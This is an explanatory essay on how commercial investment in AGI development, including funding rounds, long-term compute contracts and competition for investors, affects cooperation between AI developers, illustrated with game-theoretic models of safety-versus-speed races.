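# Commercial investment in AGI development and its effect on cooperation between developers

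## The worry about money and cooperation, and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. These developers sell access to their models, most raise money from investors and lenders, and each wants to reach AGI first.

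For about a decade, people who study the risks of AI have worried that commercial investment would harm relations between developers. They fear that a company with billions at stake will hide what it learns, rush its safety work and refuse to slow down even when everyone would be better off slowing down together. The worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could easily be true while others are false, and some of the people who first raised it had quite different expectations of commercial investment.

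### Why AGI takes outside money

Most of the cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a large body of data, and developers have got better models largely by doing more of it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips now do more work for the same money, so training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which amounts to an increase of about 150-fold over four years.

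Serving customers takes compute as well. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on running them for users. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so it needed outside money to cover the difference. Revenue has risen sharply since then, but so has planned spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes developers planning infrastructure that costs far more than they earn in profit, and possibly more than they could raise by themselves.

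OpenAI's history is the best evidence that outside capital is hard to avoid, because its founders set out to avoid it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email came out through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. According to Fortune's (2026) report on the trial, both men feared AI in the hands of large profit-seeking companies. They responded by starting OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its founding statement that December called its research "free from financial obligations" and announced that donors had committed $1 billion (OpenAI, 2015).

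OpenAI received much less. OpenAI (2024) reports under $45 million from Musk and somewhat over $90 million from everyone else, and says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. OpenAI wrote this account while Musk was suing it, so it had strong reason to make its turn to investors look unavoidable. But Musk had made much the same point in a December 2018 email, writing that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year or should forget it.

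In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). That October Altman told a San Francisco audience that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI's spending on compute has since supported his prediction. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that this spending rose from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Fortune (2019) pointed out that OpenAI was at a disadvantage to developers inside large cloud businesses, which did not have to pay market rates for server time.

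In 2017 it was not yet clear that AGI development would need so much money. That October the Czech AI company GoodAI held a workshop in Tokyo on how to avoid an AI race, where participants listed their assumptions with a counter-assumption for each. One assumption was that AGI would need a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership recorded the counter-assumption that a few key insights would be critical and that small groups might supply them. If small groups had done so, there would have been much less reason to worry about the effect of money on cooperation.

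### The worry as a chain of claims

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Large sums will flow into AGI development.
2. The money will raise the reward for secrecy and for speed.
3. Developers will therefore share less, spend less on safety and fail to agree to hold back.

Large sums have now been invested in AGI development, and they could raise the reward for secrecy and speed in several ways. Investment can increase the extra value a developer expects from reaching AGI first. It can leave a developer with debts and contracts to pay whatever happens. It can also make technical knowledge worth hiding and give investors a say in decisions. These effects can occur separately. A company whose founder controls every vote can still owe large sums for data centres, and a company with no debt can still expect to gain a lot from being first.

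Incentives alone don't show how developers will behave. Reputation, law, or staff who threaten to leave may stop a developer from doing what the money rewards. Even when developers do behave as feared, money may not be the reason. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed or had investors to please, Altman wanted somebody to beat Google to AI because he distrusted whoever might win otherwise. Racing is therefore weak evidence of money's influence. Measuring that influence would require comparing how hard developers race now with how hard they would race without the money, which nobody can observe directly.

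### Three kinds of cooperation

Rivals can cooperate by sharing knowledge, following common safety standards, or slowing down. There is no good reason to expect money to affect all three equally.

A developer can share knowledge without waiting for anyone's agreement, but rivals can then use what it shares. If the finding makes models more capable, the developer could lose a great deal by sharing it, and more as the market grows. It usually loses less by sharing a way to catch a model's mistakes, and it may gain if that helps a rival avoid an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. If money makes developers secretive, published research on capabilities should dry up well before published research on safety does.

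Common standards burden every developer, but they don't change who is ahead as long as everyone complies. The difficulty is checking compliance. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collects researchers' comments on the subject. One of them, the computer scientist Susan Craw, thought such standards would be hard to police unless people simply accepted the principle behind them. Commercial pressure gives a company more reason to cheat and to suspect that others are cheating.

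Holding back is hardest for a business, so if the worry about money and cooperation is right anywhere, it should be right about commercial developers. A month's delay means a month of lost sales while payments on data centres still fall due, and a single rival that refuses to wait can take the customers of those who do. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

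Openness is different from cooperation and can work against it. In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model an AI race in which the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 meeting of the nonprofit Foresight Institute. If one team is far ahead and everybody knows it, that team can be careful without losing its lead. If the teams are level and can see each other's progress in detail, each has a reason to skimp a little more on safety to get in front. Duettmann and colleagues also guess that, in practice, teams that share more will trust each other more, and that this will probably outweigh the added danger.

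Secrecy can also protect the public. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In early 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. To outsiders, such a decision looks the same as protecting a trade secret. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of Foresight's 2019 meeting, warned that organisations might use social responsibility as a pretext for keeping work secret to protect their intellectual property. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, has since called the fear about GPT-2 misplaced, though it may still have been sincere. A fall in publishing is therefore weak evidence of commercial influence unless we know what the developer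 stopped publishing and why.

### What the early writers expected of money

The best-known early statement on cooperation is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which a group of researchers drew up in 2017. The principle on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." It doesn't mention money, but the people Conn asked about it brought up commerce. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries or corporations with "a stake in secrecy". Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, thought the problem was selfishness, since the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will fall disproportionately to you.

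Conn also quotes Musk, who gave a different reason for racing. Musk said companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that races will crush one that does not. If Greene is right, a credible promise to share the gains takes away the motive to race, but on Musk's account even a thoroughly public-spirited company will keep racing until it has some assurance about its rivals. Greene's "only reason" also seems too strong given Altman's email to Musk two years earlier.

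Heavy investment in machine intelligence was already apparent when GoodAI held its first workshop, in Prague in May 2017. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) described this investment as reaching "astronomical amounts" and thought that competition was already affecting where researchers worked. They feared that slow, tedious safety work would stop being a priority once a race began. They proposed starting with cooperation that costs little commercially, such as developing talent together, and building trust from there. They also suggested a kind of safety helpline, which a developer could consult without revealing who it was or what it was building. This proposal is rather shrewd because it accepts that developers have commercial reasons for secrecy and lets them seek safety advice anyway.

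By the time of the Tokyo workshop, the worry had eased somewhat. Rosa and colleagues thought ordinary progress in specialised AI would increase competitive pressure without starting a winner-takes-all race. They noted that a race could start from any motive, including a wish to help humanity as fast as possible. Some of the discussion treated competition as useful, something to guide rather than avoid.

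In the report on Foresight's 2018 meeting, Duettmann and colleagues suggested that commercial money might delay AGI, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry. They thought industry might put most of its energy into profitable short-term tools and neglect the basic research that a real breakthrough would need, with DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and OpenAI as possible exceptions. This prediction has held up poorly, because the models that sell turned out to be the same ones that developers hope to turn into AGI. The report is more useful now for its observation that companies collaborated little, apart from some joint papers and the Partnership on AI, an industry body. Later investment may have reduced cooperation, but there was not much of it in 2018.

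OpenAI was by then preparing to raise money itself, and its Charter reflects this. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to help a sufficiently careful rival that got close to AGI first.

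The most hopeful of these early texts, a mid-2018 forum post titled *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, treats the effect of money as something policy can change. It draws an analogy with workplace accidents. A company held responsible for accidents has a reason to build a culture of safety, and that culture can outlast the rule that prompted it. Liability, antitrust, intellectual property and privacy law might similarly push today's AI companies to collaborate, and the field that eventually builds AGI would inherit the habit. One commenter doubted that governments would aim such rules at the right problems, and preferred guidelines that researchers adopt voluntarily and legislators perhaps codify later. The author replied that voluntary arrangements work only to the extent that everyone has an incentive to follow them, and that developers in a race lack that incentive. *Avoiding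 AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018), written a few months later, proposes a middle course, an industry body that would regulate its own members to favour safety over capabilities.

These writers were predicting how investment would affect a developer's behaviour. None of them had measured the effect, and in 2018 there was little to measure.

### The opposite expectation

Others expected commercial money to help. A rich company can pay for safety researchers and the compute they need. OpenAI has made a version of this argument, saying that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Only a developer with a great deal of money has such models. A company with paying customers also has a reputation to lose. John Havens of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, told Conn that cutting corners on safety means losing the chance to offer a better product, and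 that companies that take standards seriously will find ways to build trust. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield later worked out when markets and the law would reward that kind of care.

Havens's argument is strongest for harms that customers can see and blame on the seller, such as careless handling of their personal data. It is weaker for harms that fall on strangers or arrive years after the sale. Greene had those cases in mind, where a company raises the odds of a shared harm to improve its chance of a private gain.

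The two expectations are compatible, since the same investment can pay for more safety work and make delay more expensive. In April 2026 Altman defended buying huge amounts of compute while OpenAI's revenue was still relatively small. In the same statement he said he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such a period would become more expensive for OpenAI as its bill for compute grew.

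## How much money has come in and what it commits developers to

OpenAI's donors gave it about $135 million during its years as a nonprofit. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single round, roughly 900 times as much. Investors have put similar sums into its rivals. The developers have committed to pay their compute suppliers far more than they have raised, in contracts that run for years. These commitments matter more for cooperation than the sums raised, because a developer must meet most of them regardless of its sales.

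### What investors had paid by late 2026

OpenAI's March round valued the company at $852 billion, and most of the money came from three companies. Amazon committed $50 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). In the autumn OpenAI sought another $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target after AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The first $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. Citing CNBC, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts the whole round at $15 billion and the company's value at $1.25 trillion.

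Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), when it raised $65 billion. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, selling shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other business partners bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50 but soon fell. Anthropic's finance chief sold some at $90 to $92 eight days later, according to an official disclosure (Rao, *Form 4*, 2026).

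CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic's IPO a record, ahead of the $75 billion that Elon Musk's SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. SpaceX counts as an AI developer because it merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, before listing. Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers* puts SpaceX's value at $1.77 trillion, but that includes its rocket business and the social network X, so the figure doesn't show how much investors paid for AI.

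Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for data centres out of the profits of their older businesses. Google also plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### How capital turns into pressure

Shareholders' money commits a company to fairly little. The company never has to repay it, and a developer with plenty of cash can wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument on the day of the listing, saying that the money put the company in a stronger financial position and that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Whether he is right depends on what Anthropic spends the money on.

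Data centres take years to build, so a developer has to book computing capacity long before it knows what it will sell. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it books too little and cannot pay if it books too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

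Prices also favour long contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute booked for years ahead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

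Long contracts for computing capacity are cheaper but hard to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay its three main cloud providers: $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks it, though it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

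About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

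A developer with fixed bills and uncertain revenue needs either a better model to keep its customers or new investors to cover any shortfall, and a better model also helps attract investors. When OpenAI approached investors in the autumn of 2026, it told them that its growth had accelerated after it launched the model GPT-6 Astra.

A developer that owes money for chips whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by stopping a training run, but it could use the chips to serve customers instead. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply. If Anthropic paused training and sold the spare capacity, its revenue might even rise until rivals released something better.

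### What Anthropic owes

Within days of Anthropic's first public filing on 26 October 2026, press reports put its commitments at anything from $417 billion to about $800 billion. Anthropic had left the table of its total obligations blank, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and included different ones:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $417 billion for deals starting in 2026 and 2027, and a further $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is probably a mistake, since Anthropic signed its large contracts with Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026.
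- Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone, and up to $750 billion once leased chips come in.
- Tom's Hardware adds up the chip contracts and arrives at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November with a total of $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. Reuters saw a September draft with a total of $518 billion, and reported that about 80% of that total was for commitments that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay for regardless of use, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

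The ratio of Anthropic's commitments to its revenue is a poor guide to how burdensome those commitments are, because it halved in three months and ignores when the payments fall due. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the lowest total for the commitments, $417 billion, is nearly 13 years of revenue. It took in about as much in the third quarter alone (an early figure was $16.8 billion, the final one $17.0 billion), which cuts the ratio to about six years. At the third-quarter pace, the full $900.9 billion is about 13 years of revenue.

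Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. In the third quarter, compute cost 58% of revenue. To keep that share while spending $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, so it could well reach that level.

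If Anthropic did stand still, with revenue fixed at the third-quarter pace, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, some $163 billion less than its commitments for the period. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sales added about $105 billion, so covering the gap would leave about $74 billion for staff, partners' fees and everything else. Those costs came to nearly $6 billion in the third quarter, so on this rough estimate the money would run out some time in 2030. The contracts therefore don't force Anthropic to rush out its next model, and Amodei has a point about the strength of its position. But a developer that paused alone would do worse than this, because its customers could leave for a rival's newer model, which they couldn't do if every developer paused together.

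Anthropic's reported loss is a much worse measure of the pressure. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operations lost only $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. The notes rose in value because investors had come to think Anthropic was worth much more. If a lender can exchange a $1 billion note for shares that have risen to $5 billion, the accounts show the extra $4 billion as a loss, although the company has paid nothing. In cash terms, Anthropic came out $3.9 billion ahead over the same six months, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

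OpenAI needs another funding round soon, whereas for Anthropic the next round is closer to a precaution. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. At that rate, the $15 billion from the autumn round would last about four months, though OpenAI can also draw on what remains of the money it raised in March.

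### Competing for the same investors

Developers compete for capital as well as customers. In October 2024, Reuters reported, OpenAI asked investors in an earlier round not to back five named rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. If OpenAI wanted to avoid sharing investors with its rivals, it failed, because Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture firm Sequoia Capital have since put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic.

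OpenAI then tried to reach investors before Anthropic did. *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes OpenAI meeting large funds the same week Anthropic held an investor day. One person told Reuters that OpenAI wanted to finish fundraising before Anthropic's accounts prompted comparisons, and some investors thought it was trying to secure money that would otherwise go into Anthropic's shares. OpenAI also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by counting the full value of sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's share. Anthropic answered that it follows established accounting practice.

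This contest means that a pause would hurt a developer financially well before any bill falls due. Investors compare the two companies' growth within weeks of each other. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but this fell short of expectations, and some investors argued for a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion that Anthropic wanted. A developer that had held back a model for those three months would have had weaker growth to show investors.

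Concern about AI safety can also make investors reluctant. The Reuters report lists growing concern about it among the reasons for their reluctance that autumn, alongside rising bond yields and the cost of data centres. A serious accident at one developer could make it harder for all of them to raise money, which gives each some interest in its rivals' safety. The incentive to grow is stronger, because a developer gets the whole benefit of its own growth but bears only part of the harm when investors lose confidence in the industry.

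### Rivals that own and supply each other

Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, but they are also its shareholders, suppliers, resellers and customers. Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are now converting into nonvoting shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is investing up to $40 billion, according to *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* by saanyaojha. Both companies sell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services. Google and the chip company Broadcom have also agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying for some of its compute. Epoch AI says this makes the debt cheaper.

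SpaceX is a more surprising partner, since its xAI division makes the rival model Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, under a contract that either side could end with 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That monthly payment would be more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month.

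Such ties should give rivals some reason to get along, but only a small one unless the stake is large, because a company that owns part of a competitor recovers only that share of what it loses to it. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic and lost business worth $10 billion to it, Google would get back $1 billion and still have a strong reason to fight for the other $9 billion. The business partners also can't easily press for restraint, because they mainly hold shares without votes, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses.

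Supply contracts create a stronger common interest, but it is an interest in growth. The minimum Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon is about 19% of the $578 billion that customers have promised Amazon's cloud business. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all benefit if Anthropic keeps growing and pays its bills. If Anthropic defaults, Google loses as both a supplier and a guarantor. These suppliers have good reason to help Anthropic avoid a damaging accident, but much less reason to welcome a long slowdown that would leave it unable to pay.

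Anthropic treats the ties partly as a danger. It warns in its prospectus that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete, Forlini reports. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic has begun leasing data centres directly, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

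## How a bigger prize shifts effort from safety to speed

The prize is the extra value a developer expects from reaching AGI first instead of later. It puts pressure on a developer only because a rival might win it, whereas compute contracts create pressure regardless of what rivals do. Economists and philosophers have modelled the pressure from the prize in several ways. In most of their models, a developer weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster. A simple hypothetical game illustrates this tradeoff.

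### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers can each go safe or go fast. The numbers here are made up for illustration. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth V. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance of winning. Each fast developer adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would destroy the prize and each developer's existing business, worth 100.

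When both developers go safe, each expects 0.5V, where V is the value of the prize. A developer that goes fast alone has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an 80% chance of winning the prize. It also has a 10% chance of losing 100, so it expects 0.9 × 0.8 × V − 10, or 0.72V − 10. When both go fast, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each expects 0.8 × 0.5 × V − 20, or 0.4V − 20.

| What the developers do | Expected payoff | At V = 20 | At V = 60 |
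|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe, each gets | 0.5V | 10 | 30 |
| One fast, the fast one gets | 0.72V − 10 | 4.4 | 33.2 |
| One fast, the safe one gets | 0.18V − 10 | −6.4 | 0.8 |
| Both fast, each gets | 0.4V − 20 | −12 | 4 |

Against a safe rival, going fast is better when 0.72V − 10 is more than 0.5V, which happens once V exceeds about 45. Against a fast rival, it is better when 0.4V − 20 is more than 0.18V − 10, which gives the same threshold. So at V = 20 both developers stay safe and get 10 each. At V = 60 each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so they get 4 each instead of the 30 each they would get if both stayed safe. This change comes entirely from the larger prize, since neither developer has become greedier or more reckless.

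The threshold also depends on what the developers already have. If each had a business worth 200, going fast would be worthwhile only for a prize above about 91. Investment could therefore encourage safety by building up a business worth protecting, as well as encourage speed by raising the prize. But much of a developer's market value reflects hopes about the future, so a rising valuation doesn't show that its existing business has grown faster than the prize.

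When V is between 45 and 50, both developers go fast even though each expects a loss. At V = 48, each expects to lose 0.8. A developer that switched to safe would expect to lose 1.4, because its rival would still be creating danger and would probably also take the prize. If both had stayed safe, each would have expected to gain 24.

### More rivals, and more to lose if a rival wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between teams to build AI first. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

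In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The quantity e is called "enmity", and it measures how much worse off a team is when a rival succeeds in its place, so it represents the size of the prize. A company that would gain nothing from a rival's success has an e of 1, even if it feels no hostility toward the rival.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n when there are n equal teams. Gain and cost balance at

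s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls when e rises or when more teams join. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, three run a 33% risk of disaster and five run a 60% risk. Halving e cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk here. With the same μ and e, two teams run no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everyone knows everyone's. A leader who sees that a rival is close has reason to skimp on safety, and a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. But when e and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. And if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom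 beats a large field.

A high μ means that capability decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. I would not count on AGI's dependence on expensive compute to make μ high, with the best-funded developer winning however careful it is. Safety research uses compute too, so a developer that does less of it has more left for making its models capable.

### Whether richer developers are more dangerous

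The teams in *Racing to the precipice* have no budgets, so the model doesn't cover what happens when investors give them more to spend. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom", the paper's term.

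When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. The formula for s above suggests that this is because a firm's safety work protects people only if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. If the firms are equal, each one's chance of winning falls from one half with two firms to one tenth with ten.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. The two developers in the invented game are in the same position when V is between 45 and 50.

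*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats AGI as an investment whose timing each firm chooses, also finds that firms race towards an expected loss. In that model even an existential catastrophe does not necessarily deter them, whereas in the two-developer game a bigger loss does. The difference is probably how much risk a developer can remove by its own restraint. In the game, going safe always removes 10 points of risk. But if a rival's haste would make the danger just as great anyway, a developer faces the same loss whichever option it chooses, so the loss doesn't affect its decision.

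The most important result for judging investment is that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. More resources can lower that risk when there are few firms, but they raise it when the number of firms is above the critical number.

The effect could reverse because a firm's speed affects both its odds against rivals and the date at which somebody reaches AGI. The better funded the firms are, the less any one of them can change that date. Suppose that three equal firms expect AGI in 12 years, and that the wait depends on their combined speed. If one of them halves its speed, the expected wait grows to 14.4 years. If all three are so well funded that they expect AGI within a year, the same cut adds only about ten weeks.

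When there are few firms and AGI is worth having on balance, a firm spends on speed partly to get AGI sooner. Extra money weakens that reason because AGI is coming soon anyway, and the firm has more to gain by making its own AGI safe. When there are many firms and AGI is bad for each of them on balance, a firm limits its spending on speed because it would like AGI to come later. Extra money weakens this reason for restraint, since slowing down would now hardly delay AGI. The firm still wants to win, so it puts more into speed.

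In this model, the effect of investment on safety therefore depends on who receives it. Funding a new competitor makes the race riskier, but funding one of a few existing developers could make AGI safer when it arrives. Dziuda similarly suggested that governments limit the number of competitors and then support them. The result concerns only the chance of doom given that AGI has arrived, so it doesn't account for governments and outside researchers having less time to prepare if AGI comes sooner.

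Nobody knows which side of the critical number the industry is on. UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions. That may be right, but a leader who thought AGI was dangerous but worth having on balance would behave the same way. The models also assume that firms choose their strategy only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption and lets rivals watch each other and stop.

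### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of these effects. In its model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three own. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their combined value would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

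There are two reasons for the difference. First, each developer can improve its odds of winning the prize by arriving earlier, but only by reducing the others' odds. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since someone wins the prize at any speed. Second, each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. With three developers, each counts a third of the danger it adds.

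The model compares the two through the amount of danger that one more month of delay would have to remove before a developer accepted the delay. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25% of cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over the period. That is just enough to make up for being paid a month later. For a racing developer it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own. The remaining term, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. At the chosen value of 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Nr comes to 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%, so a racing developer refuses any delay that removes less than about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure under the common rule.

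Gan then takes away each force in turn:

| Forces at work | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%. The order matters so much because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

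The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, which leaves most of the gap to the hazard externality. Shrinking the prize would weaken the contest, but each developer would still ignore most of the harm it might do to others.

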